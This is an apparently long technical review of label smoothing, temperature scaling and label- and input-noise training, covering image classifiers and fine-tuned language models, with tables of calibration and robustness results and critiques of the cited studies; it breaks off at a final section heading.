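Label smoothing was introduced to make image classifiers slightly more accurate, and researchers measured its effect on calibration only later. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* while improving a network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They derived it as the average effect of label noise that occasionally replaces the correct label with a random one. They were concerned that a network trained on hard labels may overfit by learning to give every training label full probability. Doing so also requires large gaps between logits, which are slow to undo because the gradient on a single logit never exceeds 1.

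Label smoothing with a strength of 0.1 lowered the error rate of the network's first guesses from 23.1 to 22.8 percent, or about 145 fewer mistakes on 48,238 test pictures. The next change tested, splitting large filters into smaller ones, lowered the error rate four times as much. Later results were uneven. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, cite a speech recognizer whose word error rate fell from 8.9 to about 7 percent with smoothing. In their own experiments, accuracy rose by 0.6 points on CIFAR-100 but did not improve on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

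### Temperature scaling, the cheap alternative

In the meantime, networks had become more accurate and less well calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, documented this trend and recommended a remedy that leaves the training labels alone. Temperature scaling divides all the logits of a finished model by one number $T$, the temperature:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

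The engineer chooses the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a set of labelled examples, usually held out from training. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes the procedure. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence. For example, with two classes and a logit gap of 4, confidence is 98 percent at $T=1$ and 89 percent at $T=1.9$. Accuracy doesn't change because the largest logit stays the largest. The ranking of predictions by confidence also stays the same with two classes, though it can shift somewhat with more.

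Müller and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks. The numbers are expected calibration errors, with the temperature or smoothing strength in brackets.

| Task | Neither | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 0.150 | 0.021 (1.9) | 0.024 (0.05) |
| ImageNet pictures | 0.071 | 0.022 (1.4) | 0.035 (0.1) |
| English–German translation | 0.056 | 0.018 (1.13) | 0.019 (0.1) |

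Label smoothing and temperature scaling each removed at least half of the calibration error. Temperature scaling removed slightly more each time, although Müller and colleagues did not tune the smoothing strength much on ImageNet. These results are a weak case for smoothing if calibration is the only goal, since an engineer can fit a temperature in moments after training and remove it later.

Translation is the one task where label smoothing improved results more than adjusting the temperature could. A translation model usually builds its output with beam search, which keeps several partial sentences and compares their probabilities, so the model's confidence affects the text it produces. Müller and colleagues raised the temperature of the unsmoothed model and got slightly better translations, as measured by BLEU, a score for overlap with human reference translations, but no temperature made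 them as good as the smoothed model's. Changing the smoothed model's temperature made both its calibration and its translations worse, so its original temperature was already close to the best. Yet the unsmoothed model had lower cross-entropy on correct translations at every temperature. Better calibration therefore explains only part of the gain in BLEU, and the rest remains unexplained.

Temperature scaling needs correct labels in the held-out set. Suppose a ten-class model is right 90 percent of the time, but a fifth of the held-out labels are wrong at random. Its measured accuracy will be only about 72 percent, and the fitted temperature will make its confidence far too low. Penso found calibration methods more susceptible to label noise than training, and proposed correcting the fit with an estimate of the noise. When a dataset's labels are doubtful, a small set of carefully checked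 labels may therefore be more useful for calibration than for training.

### Smoothed teachers

The same experiments also revealed a drawback in knowledge distillation, where a small "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". These probabilities contain more information than the labels do. If the teacher gives a picture 90 percent "toy poodle", 9 percent "miniature poodle" and almost nothing for "tench", a fish, the student can learn which classes look alike.

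Müller and colleagues first noticed the problem with handwritten digits. A teacher trained with hard labels and dropout, another regularization method, had a test error of 0.67 percent, and its student had 0.74 percent. Replacing dropout with label smoothing lowered the teacher's error to 0.59 percent but raised the student's to 0.91 percent. On CIFAR-10, smoothing also made the teachers more accurate, but their students did no better than students trained directly on smoothed labels, and sometimes did worse.

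Their explanation is the logit clustering described earlier. Smoothing pushes the logits of all the wrong classes towards the same value, so the teacher's outputs are nearly the same for a poodle that looks a bit like another breed and one that doesn't. This loss of information doesn't show up in the teacher's accuracy or calibration error.

### Smoothing labels that are already wrong

All these experiments used standard datasets without added errors. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, asked whether smoothing also helps when many labels are wrong. They showed that smoothing, although it amounts to adding more symmetric noise, is related to loss correction, a family of methods that adjust the loss for the rates at which classes get confused. They also found that smoothing the teacher helps when distilling from noisy data, the reverse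 of the result on clean data. Chen, Ziyin and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization*, also derived a benefit for partly mislabelled data and predicted a single best smoothing strength.

That best strength depends on the noise, and Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, argued that it can be negative. Their reasoning is easiest to follow with two classes. If the flip rate is $e$ and the smoothing strength is $\varepsilon$, the average target for the true class is

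$$(1-\varepsilon)(1-e)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the strength that would work best on clean labels, where the target for the true class is $1-\varepsilon^*/2$. The two targets are equal when

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\varepsilon^*-2e}{1-2e}$$

If $\varepsilon^*$ is 0.2, the best strength falls to 0.11 at a flip rate of 5 percent and to zero at 10 percent, where the wrong labels already provide all the smoothing needed. At 20 percent it is −0.33. Negative smoothing sharpens the label. With three classes and a strength of −0.3, the target is 1.2 for the recorded class and −0.1 for each of the others, so the loss falls without limit as the model's probabilities for the other classes approach zero. This makes training unstable, and Wei and colleagues often had to start with ordinary cross-entropy and switch to negative smoothing later.

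They tested this on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise. The columns give the flip rate, and the numbers are test accuracies in percent.

| Smoothing strength | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 92.9 | 88.9 | 81.5 | 73.2 |
| 0.4 | 93.1 | 87.1 | 81.5 | 74.2 |
| 0 | 91.4 | 85.1 | 80.4 | 75.3 |
| −0.4 | 93.6 | 87.6 | 81.6 | 76.0 |
| −6 | 93.1 | 88.9 | 84.5 | 77.4 |

At 60 percent noise, positive smoothing was worse than none and negative smoothing was best, as predicted. The other columns fit the theory less well. At 20 percent, strong positive and strong negative smoothing were equally good, and on clean labels a slightly negative strength was best. For the smoothed runs with noisy labels, Wei and colleagues also reported the better of two training procedures, which may make smoothing look better than it is compared with plain training. With class-dependent noise at 20 percent,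 positive smoothing did better, at 90.5 percent to 89.7 percent.

The formula also leaves out memorization, because it averages over all the wrong labels an example might have received. Methods designed to limit memorization did much better than label smoothing in the same paper. At 60 percent noise, one of them, ELR, reached 88.9 percent accuracy, compared with 77.8 for negative smoothing and 75.0 for positive, each at its best point during training.

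Negative smoothing is also a doubtful choice for calibration. Wei and colleagues say it makes the model confident when it is right and unconfident when it is wrong, but they measure confidence as the probability of the true class minus the average probability of the others. On a wrong prediction, a very low value means that the model gives the true class almost no probability, so the mistake is not a cautious one.

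### Fine-tuned language models

A language model is also a classifier, because at each position in a text it chooses the next token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. After training it on large amounts of text, developers usually fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good responses. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, compared open models before and after this instruction tuning on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge. The tuned models were visibly more overconfident, whichever instruction data their developers had used. Huang, Lu and Zeng cite a possible reason from earlier findings, which is that fine-tuning makes a model's internal features less diverse.

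They then fine-tuned three models themselves on three instruction datasets, with and without smoothing of 0.1 on every target token. These are the MMLU results for two of the datasets:

| Model and dataset | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, smoothed | ECE, plain | ECE, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 57.9% | 59.0% | 0.134 | 0.094 |
| LLaMA3-8B, Alpaca | 63.8% | 63.6% | 0.113 | 0.073 |
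| Gemma2-2B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.2% | 0.343 | 0.125 |
| Mistral-7B, OpenHermes | 60.2% | 60.2% | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| LLaMA3-8B, OpenHermes | 65.4% | 64.6% | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| Gemma2-2B, OpenHermes | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.353 | 0.016 |

Smoothing lowered the calibration error in every case, sometimes to almost zero. It never reduced accuracy by more than 0.8 points on MMLU or one point on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions. The dataset also mattered, since LLaMA3-8B was better calibrated after training on OpenHermes without smoothing than after training on Alpaca with it.

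Huang, Lu and Zeng discuss temperature scaling in their theory but did not test a temperature-scaled model, so their results don't show whether smoothing beats it. Judging by the earlier evidence from image classifiers, a temperature fitted after fine-tuning might well have removed most of the same error.

The benefit also depends on the model. For LLaMA3 models fine-tuned on the same data, it was clear with 8 billion parameters, much smaller with 3 billion and smaller again with 1 billion. Huang, Lu and Zeng trace this to a limit on how confident a small model can be. The network sums up the text so far in a list of $D$ numbers, called the hidden state, and multiplies it by a matrix to get one logit for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. If the matrix and the entries of the hidden state have bounded size, the logits as a whole can't be larger than $\rho\sqrt D$, where $\rho$ combines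 the two bounds. The most confident prediction within this limit has one high logit and $V-1$ equal low ones. For a large vocabulary, its top probability is about

$$\frac{1}{1+(V-1)e^{-\rho\sqrt D}}$$

A hypothetical model with a vocabulary of 128,000 and $\rho\sqrt D=12$ can never be more than 56 percent confident in a token. Doubling the hidden size multiplies $\sqrt D$ by 1.41 and raises this limit to 99 percent. A larger vocabulary lowers the limit because the unlikely tokens together take up more probability. Label smoothing only makes a model less confident, so it has little to correct in a model that can't become overconfident.

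This account is plausible but incomplete. Nothing fixes $\rho$, and a small model could make up for a short hidden state with larger weights. Gemma2-2B also fits the account poorly. It has a hidden size of only 2,304 and a vocabulary of 256,000, yet it was the most overconfident of the three models in the table and gained most from smoothing. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to logit softcapping, which squeezes the logits into a fixed range. But softcapping makes the logits smaller, which by their formula should limit confidence even more.

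Smoothing also makes it harder to save memory when the vocabulary is large. Recent programs for computing cross-entropy save memory by storing only the logit of the correct token, but the smoothed loss needs the sum of all the logits. For a batch of 8,192 tokens, the standard implementation used 28,000 megabytes of memory. Huang, Lu and Zeng wrote a version that adds up the logits block by block, which used 1,164 megabytes and took about 30 percent less time.

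### Worse at spotting its own mistakes

Label smoothing harms a model's ability to rank its right answers above its wrong ones by confidence, which calibration error doesn't measure. In selective classification, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the other cases on, for example to a doctor. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The risk at a given coverage depends on how confidence ranks the predictions, not on the confidence values themselves.

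Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained two kinds of network on ImageNet and a third to label every pixel in street scenes, varying only the smoothing strength between runs. When the models had to answer every input, the smoothed ones made slightly fewer mistakes. As the models were allowed to reject more of the inputs they were least confident about, the smoothed ones soon did worse than the unsmoothed ones, and stronger smoothing increased the harm. An ImageNet user who tolerates errors in 1 percent of accepted answers could accept almost none of the smoothed models' answers. In one street scene, both the smoothed and unsmoothed networks mistook part of a sidewalk for road, but only the smoothed one was highly confident about it.

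The gap grew when the test data included sketches, which the networks had not seen in training. Xia and colleagues combined 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes and looked at the 10% of images with the highest confidence.

| Smoothing strength | Wrong, photographs | Wrong, sketches | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 of 7,940 | 74 of 1,148 | 1.8% |
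| 0.1 | 174 of 7,422 | 296 of 1,666 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 225 of 6,808 | 549 of 2,280 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 258 of 6,726 | 647 of 2,362 | 10.0% |

With label smoothing at the usual strength of 0.1, the number of confident mistakes nearly tripled. Most of the additional mistakes were on sketches, where a warning would have been most useful.

At first sight this is surprising. Smoothing lowers the top probability of every target by the same rule, so a network that fitted all its targets equally well would keep the same ranking. Xia and colleagues explain the damage by the fact that networks fit some inputs better than others. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a logit is the model's probability minus the target. Smoothing changes only the target, so we can subtract one gradient from the other to see what it adds. For the logit of the predicted class, the extra downward push is

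$$\varepsilon\left(1-P_{\text{error}}-\frac1K\right)$$

where $P_{\text{error}}$ is the probability that the prediction is wrong. With ten classes and a strength of 0.1, the push is 0.09 if the prediction is certainly right. If it is certainly wrong, the push is −0.01, which slightly raises the logit. So of two predictions with the same confidence, smoothing holds back the one that is more likely to be right.

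This derivation is about training, but the harm shows up on new data, so Xia and colleagues checked it there. They grouped a ResNet-50's predictions on new pictures by confidence and compared the top logits of right and wrong predictions within each group. Wrong predictions had higher top logits in the network trained with label smoothing, as the formula suggests, but there was little difference without smoothing.

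The check also points to a repair. If wrong predictions have a higher top logit at the same confidence, the logit contains information about errors that the softmax probability leaves out. Xia and colleagues recover it with logit normalization, a method from Cattelan and Silva. After shifting the logits so that they average zero, it replaces the usual confidence with

$$\frac{\max_k z_k}{\bigl(\sum_k|z_k|^p\bigr)^{1/p}}$$

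where the exponent $p$ is chosen to give the best ranking on held-out data. Take two invented predictions over four classes, with logits $(3,-1,-1,-1)$ and $(5,\,2.1,-3.55,-3.55)$. Softmax gives the top class about 95 percent in both. With $p=2$, the new score is 0.87 for the first and 0.68 for the second, which has the higher top logit and one close rival. The second prediction therefore goes to the doctor first.

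Normalization restored most of the ability to rank errors that the models had lost through smoothing, and they kept their small gain in accuracy. It barely helped models trained without smoothing. A developer who knows that a model was smoothed can repair its ranking with little effort, but many don't know, because smoothing is such a common default for ImageNet that some papers don't mention it. Xia and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why large comparisons of published classifiers have found accurate models that are bad at ranking their errors.

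### Labels from people who disagree

Label smoothing applies the same amount of uncertainty to every example. Soft labels built from several people's answers vary by example, because people disagree about some examples much more than others. When the majority is right, the minority votes are label errors, and researchers usually discard them. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson et al., 2019) kept them, training classifiers on the distribution of labels from about 51 people for each of a set of CIFAR-10 pictures. According to *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026), this improved both robustness and calibration. But Kohli notes that neither that study nor the work that followed it tried a range of smoothing strengths. Smoothing would have been the natural baseline because it needs no extra annotation.

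Kohli ran this comparison on a dataset of 3,113 sentence pairs, each with 100 judgments of whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Smoothing of 0.3 sets every target to 80 percent for the majority answer and 10 percent for each of the others, whether the annotators split 98–1–1 or 45–40–15. Soft labels built from the annotators' judgments use the actual split.

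The comparison uses two measures besides ECE. The first, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the annotators' distribution and is zero for a perfect match. The second is the correlation between the entropies of these two distributions. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread, so a high correlation means that the model's probabilities tend to be more evenly spread on the pairs that annotators disagree about more. The results are averages over five training runs.

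| Training labels | ECE (majority vote) | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.036 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Majority vote, then temperature scaling | 0.038 | 0.212 | 0.491 |
| Smoothing 0.05 | 0.047 | 0.199 | 0.489 |
| Smoothing 0.2 | 0.077 | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Smoothing 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.446 |
| All 100 annotators | 0.098 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

Smoothing brought the model's probabilities closer to the annotators' on average but never helped it distinguish disputed pairs from clear ones. When Kohli sorted the test pairs into thirds by disagreement, the model with smoothing of 0.3 had a KL divergence of 0.177 in all three. Compared with training on the annotators' labels, smoothing of 0.5 gave a slightly lower divergence on the most disputed third (0.143 against 0.167) but more than twice the divergence on the clearest (0.265 against 0.121).

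ECE gives the opposite result, and smoothing made it worse at every strength. One reason is that the plain model was hardly overconfident to begin with, since its best temperature was only about 1.05. The other is that ECE treats the majority answer as simply correct, so if people split 62–25–13 and the model gives exactly those probabilities, it counts as underconfident. Training on the annotators' labels therefore looks worse than plain training by ECE and much better by the other two measures. Which ranking is right depends on whether a disputed pair has one correct answer.

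After Kohli applied temperature scaling to the smoothed models too, the best KL divergence among them was 0.161 and the best entropy correlation was 0.494. The scaled majority-vote model had a higher KL divergence, 0.212, but this difference isn't fair evidence that smoothing still helps after temperature scaling, because Kohli fitted the temperature of the smoothed models to the annotators' distributions and that of the majority-vote model to the majority votes.

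The annotators' labels also have an advantage in KL divergence, because training on them minimizes it directly. Two further tests suggest that their lead is real. When Kohli trained on labels from 80 of the annotators and evaluated against the other 20, the entropy correlation was 0.577, compared with 0.417 for the best smoothed model. With a different, larger network, the lead in entropy correlation grew from 0.154 to 0.249. Accuracy was 77.8 percent with the annotators' labels and 76.9 percent with the majority vote, a difference that could be due to chance.

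Collecting a hundred judgments per example is too expensive for most datasets, but far fewer can provide much of the benefit. Three annotators per pair gave 81 percent of the improvement in KL divergence and 51 percent of the improvement in entropy correlation. Twenty gave 94 and 89 percent. Kohli found a similar pattern in a smaller test on conversations that people had rated as safe or unsafe. Many datasets already have three to five judgments per example, and their owners could keep the individual votes at no extra cost.

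## Noisy inputs and wrong labels: experiments on accuracy and robustness

Soft labels and random flips change the answers a model learns. Adding noise to the inputs while keeping the correct answers teaches the model to give the same answer when a picture or sentence is slightly damaged. In practice, the benefit is often narrower than the protection against all small disturbances that Bishop's penalty on steep outputs suggests.

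Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained ResNet-50 networks on images with a single kind of distortion. The networks outperformed people on the distortion used in training. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on images with uniform noise, although the two look similar to people. By contrast, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, carefully tuned the strength of Gaussian and speckle noise, and the resulting network matched the best earlier methods on a benchmark that also includes blur, weather and compression. Training on noisy images can therefore protect a network against distortions absent from its training, but the benefit depends heavily on the type and amount of noise.

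### Noise in a language model's embeddings

A language model turns each token into a list of $d$ numbers, called an embedding, before it does anything else, and small random numbers can go there more easily than into the text itself. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, tried this during fine-tuning. For a text of $L$ tokens, they add to every number in every embedding

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}\,u,\qquad u\text{ drawn uniformly from }[-1,1]$$

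with a new draw each time. Since $u$ has a variance of 1/3, the noise vector for the whole text has a typical length of $\alpha/\sqrt3$, however long the text is. With $\alpha=5$ that is about 2.9. *Beyond Fine-tuning* (2024), a project on clinical language models, also got its best results with $\alpha=5$, and the same value is the default in NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.training.neftune*. (The clinical paper prints $\alpha$ inside the square root, which would make the noise less than half as strong.) Training costs almost nothing extra, and the finished model runs without noise.

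LLaMA-2-7B scored 29.8 percent on AlpacaEval when fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction dataset without noise, and 64.7 percent when fine-tuned with it. In AlpacaEval, a strong language model compares the tested model's response to each request with a reference model's response, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. On three newer datasets, adding noise improved the score by 8 to 10 percent.

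That judge also tends to give longer responses higher scores. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that correcting for this made its ranking of models agree better with human votes. Models trained with NEFTune write longer responses, and Alpaca's responses are short, so some of the 35-point gain probably comes from length. The conference version of *NEFTune* describes the improvement as one in conversational ability, since scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

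In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) later used NEFTune as a baseline on tests with correct answers. They trained on only 1,000 examples for BLESS, a test of how two words are related, and 200 each for two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TweetQA. They scored BLESS by accuracy, SQuAD by exact matches and TweetQA by word overlap with the correct answer.

| Test | Plain fine-tuning | NEFTune | Adversarial method |
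|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS, clean | 89.8 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| BLESS, one letter deleted | 60.7 | 61.2 | 65.1 |
| BLESS, two letters swapped | 56.8 | 57.2 | 62.8 |
| SQuAD, clean | 58.9 | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| SQuAD, words swapped | 32.4 | 32.7 | 35.1 |
| TweetQA, clean | 68.1 | 69.3 | 80.8 |
| TweetQA, letters deleted | 51.6 | 55.1 | 65.6 |
| TweetQA, words deleted | 56.1 | 54.3 | 64.2 |

NEFTune scored within about a point of plain fine-tuning on six of the eight tests. It gained 3.6 points on one of the other two and lost 1.8 on the other. On the damaged BLESS inputs, plain fine-tuning varied by more than two points between runs, so the differences there are not meaningful.

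The last column is Cohen and colleagues' own method, which trains on disturbances chosen to raise the model's loss. For BLESS, it considers every possible one-character edit of a training example and picks the one that should raise the loss most. For the other two tests, GPT-5.2 writes paraphrases and misspelled variants, and the method trains on whichever has the highest loss. These variants also add training data from a much stronger model, which may explain much of the 12.7-point gain on clean TweetQA questions.

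Cohen and colleagues also give a reason why random noise has a weak effect. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, including the one in which the loss rises fastest. With 768 dimensions, typically less than 4 percent of a random step's length lies in that direction. To first order, the noise raises the loss about as often as it lowers it, and the effects cancel. This argument leaves out the second-order effect behind Bishop's penalty, which doesn't cancel. It therefore explains why random noise is a weak regularizer but doesn't show that it is useless.

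In the same experiments, Cohen and colleagues also trained on the worst small disturbance of the embeddings instead of the worst character edit. This barely affected accuracy on misspelled BLESS inputs. With a deleted letter, accuracy was 60.8 percent, compared with 60.7 percent for plain fine-tuning. A misspelling changes which tokens the model receives, and this moves the embeddings much further than the small disturbances in training.

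### Scrambled instructions and misspelled text

Noise can also go into the input text. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, took 122,806 examples of instructions with good responses and damaged only the instructions, in six ways: they deleted common function words, or shuffled, deleted, replaced, inserted or misspelled about a quarter of the words. They fine-tuned four models on mixtures with 0 to 100 percent damaged instructions, then tested them on clean and damaged questions from benchmarks including MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge mentioned earlier, and BBH, a set of 23 hard reasoning tasks.

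| Model and test | Test instructions | Not tuned | Tuned on clean | Tuned on all damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, MMLU | Clean | 75.8 | 78.1 | 78.6 |
| Llama-70B, MMLU | Damaged | 68.5 | 71.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen-72B, BBH | Clean | 82.7 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| Qwen-72B, BBH | Damaged | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Qwen-7B, BBH | Clean | 66.7 | 66.8 | 66.6 |
| Qwen-7B, BBH | Damaged | 54.9 | 50.6 | 53.8 |

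Llama-70B improved on both clean and damaged questions, by at most 1.4 points. Qwen-72B did not improve on BBH. Fine-tuning on clean instructions lowered Qwen-7B's score on damaged questions by 4.3 points. Fine-tuning on damaged instructions instead left the score 3.2 points higher, which prevented most of this loss but didn't make the model more robust than it was before fine-tuning.

The smaller differences may also be chance. Llama-8B's scores on clean BBH questions were 63.0, 66.0, 62.7, 62.9 and 66.2 as the share of damaged training instructions rose from 0 to 100 percent in equal steps. These scores show no trend, which suggests that two training runs can differ by three points for reasons unrelated to the noise. The results on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, look faulty. Without tuning, Qwen-7B solved 80 percent of the problems when none of their instructions were damaged, 13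 percent when a quarter were and 43 percent when all were. Each model's four scores on tests with damaged problems are almost proportional to the share damaged, as if the scoring had counted only the damaged problems.

In a more informative side experiment, Alajrami and colleagues shuffled all the words in every instruction of one dataset, leaving none readable. Llama-8B still did slightly better on MMLU and BBH than after training on the readable version. They suggest that the model works out the task from the accompanying input and relies less on the wording. But on BBH, every fine-tuned version scored between 60.5 and 62.4, below the untuned model's 65.8, so perhaps fine-tuning simply did less harm when the instructions were unreadable.

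Character noise has larger effects because changing one letter makes the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, split the word differently. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that a single wrong character changes about three tokens on average, while deleting a whole word changes between one and two. To check this, they used the same recipe to train one model that reads single characters and three that read tokens. With 10 percent of the characters wrong, the character model kept 70 percent of its performance at judging sentence similarity, while the token models kept 49 to 55 percent.

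Tao and colleagues then fine-tuned language models on partly misspelled text. The table shows accuracy at sorting news by topic (AG News) and telling positive from negative film reviews (SST-2), after standard fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with character noise.

| Model and task | Clean | 10% of characters wrong | 30% of characters wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AG News | 67 → 68 | 67 → 69 | 46 → 59 |
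| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SST-2 | 90 → 87 | 79 → 77 | 57 → 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AG News | 76 → 72 | 76 → 73 | 61 → 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SST-2 | 91 → 91 | 83 → 88 | 55 → 74 |

Clean accuracy fell by three and four points in two of the four settings, although Tao and colleagues describe it as essentially unchanged and emphasize the gains of 13 and 19 points in the last column. In those two settings, the noise-trained models were also worse with 10 percent of the characters wrong. At 30 percent, only about one five-letter word in six is left intact, which is far beyond ordinary typing errors. On text with the occasional typo, this training could easily lose more accuracy than it gains.

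The protection extends to other disturbances in some kinds of model but not in others. In sentence-embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector, training on character noise helped only against character noise. In language models, training on missing words helped against wrong characters as much as training on wrong characters did. With either kind of training, a measure of how far the noise shifts the predicted next token fell from 0.30 to 0.17. This measures the stability of the predictions, not their accuracy. The comparison also has no control group with the same extra training on clean text, so part of the improvement may come from the extra training.

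### Tolerating wrong labels

Wrong labels are a harder case because the model learns from false answers. The best-known evidence that networks can still learn under these conditions is *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017). The paper added 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled handwritten digit, and the network still recognized more than 90 percent of new digits.

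This is possible because the correct label is still the most common one. With ten classes, the 100 random labels give each class about 10, and the clean label brings the correct class to about 11, even though 89 percent of all the labels are wrong.

For a single picture, chance easily outweighs a lead of one vote. But a network pools evidence from similar pictures. With $m$ of them, the correct class leads any given rival by $m$ votes on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20m}$. For one picture, the average lead is 1 vote and the standard deviation is 4.5. For 1,000 pictures, the average lead is 1,000 votes and the standard deviation is 141, so the correct class is almost certain to come out ahead. This also explains why Rolnick and colleagues found that heavier noise requires a larger dataset.

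The counting argument depends on errors being spread out, unlike those in the earlier example of dogs labelled "cat". *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports the same contrast in earlier work on BERT, an older language model, which was robust to random label errors but was harmed much more by realistic errors that depended on the text.

A network can tolerate label noise without benefiting from it. Networks trained on clean digits get more than 99 percent right, so the random labels in the experiment by Rolnick and colleagues reduced accuracy. *LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) weights each training example according to the model's confidence and whether its prediction matches the label, and reports the largest gains where label noise is high. If fixed wrong labels were useful, reducing their influence should not help most when there are many of them.

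### A gain from flips that change at every step

The VGG-16 experiments that Huang and colleagues used to support their theorem, mentioned earlier, do show a gain over clean labels. They used only 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 100 per class, and trained on all of them at each of 5,000 steps. Every label had a 20 percent chance of being flipped at each step, so a typical picture had a wrong label for about 1,000 steps and its correct label for about 4,000.

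Smaller experiments gave similar results. Huang and colleagues trained networks on 100 pictures of the digits 0 and 1, with heavy noise around the border, to tell the two digits apart. Flipping labels at a rate of 15 percent helped at every combination of digit brightness and border noise they tried. In simulations, flip rates of 30 and 40 percent also helped, as did multiplying each label by a random number with a mean of 1.

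The conditions in all of these tests favour flips. The training sets are tiny, so memorizing the background is easy, and training on all the examples at once removes the randomness of ordinary small-batch training. Flips may add much less when a network trains on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures in small batches with the usual regularization. Huang and colleagues also didn't train a network with the same share of wrong labels but keep those labels fixed throughout training, which would have shown directly whether the benefit comes from redrawing them.

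### Fixed flips in language-model fine-tuning

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compares training on wrong answers with training on noisy inputs, with the noise fixed in both cases. The experiments use three language models of different sizes and three tasks: judging whether a review is positive, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. The researchers altered 20, 30 or 40 percent of the training examples in one of three ways: replacing the answer with a wrong one, adding typos to about a tenth of the words in the input, or adding grammatical errors such as "it are" to the input. The test data were always clean. Each range in the table covers all three noise levels.

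| Model and task | Clean | Wrong answers, 20% | 30% | 40% | Typos | Grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, reviews | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9–91.7 | 91.3–91.4 |
| Qwen2-0.5B, reviews | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.0–94.2 | 94.2–94.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, reviews | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.0–94.4 | 93.8–94.4 |
| Qwen2-0.5B, questions | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6–70.0 | 70.5–70.7 |
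| Llama-2-7B, questions | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7–86.9 | 85.2–86.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, translation | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 51.7–53.1 | 51.9–52.7 |

Wrong labels usually did much more harm than damaged inputs. With 40 percent of the review labels flipped, most labels were still correct, but Qwen2's accuracy fell to 57.7 percent, not far above guessing. A majority of correct labels makes it possible to learn the right rule, but doesn't guarantee that a given model will learn it from 10,000 examples.

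Typos and grammatical errors mostly made no difference. On reviews, chance could move a score by about 1.5 points up or down, because the test set has only 1,000 examples. The strongest evidence of a benefit comes from Qwen2 on questions, where all six models trained on damaged inputs beat the clean one by 1.6 to 2.7 points. But all six comparisons use the same clean run, so a slightly low score on that run, by chance, could produce the whole pattern.

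The one apparent gain from wrong labels, Llama-2's 95.1 percent accuracy on reviews with 30 percent of labels flipped, is no more convincing. Repeating the 40 percent condition with three other random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the data, gave accuracies of 95.7, 83.5 and 27.2 percent. The first is slightly better than clean training and the last is far worse than chance. A single run at this noise level is therefore weak evidence of the average effect.

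Accuracy also depended on which labels were flipped. GPT-2 reached 82.3 percent when the 40 percent were chosen at random and 75.5 percent when they were the examples with the most influence on the model. The table's figure for GPT-2 matches the second procedure, which is closer to data poisoning than to label noise.

### Does redrawing the noise explain the conflicting results on robustness?

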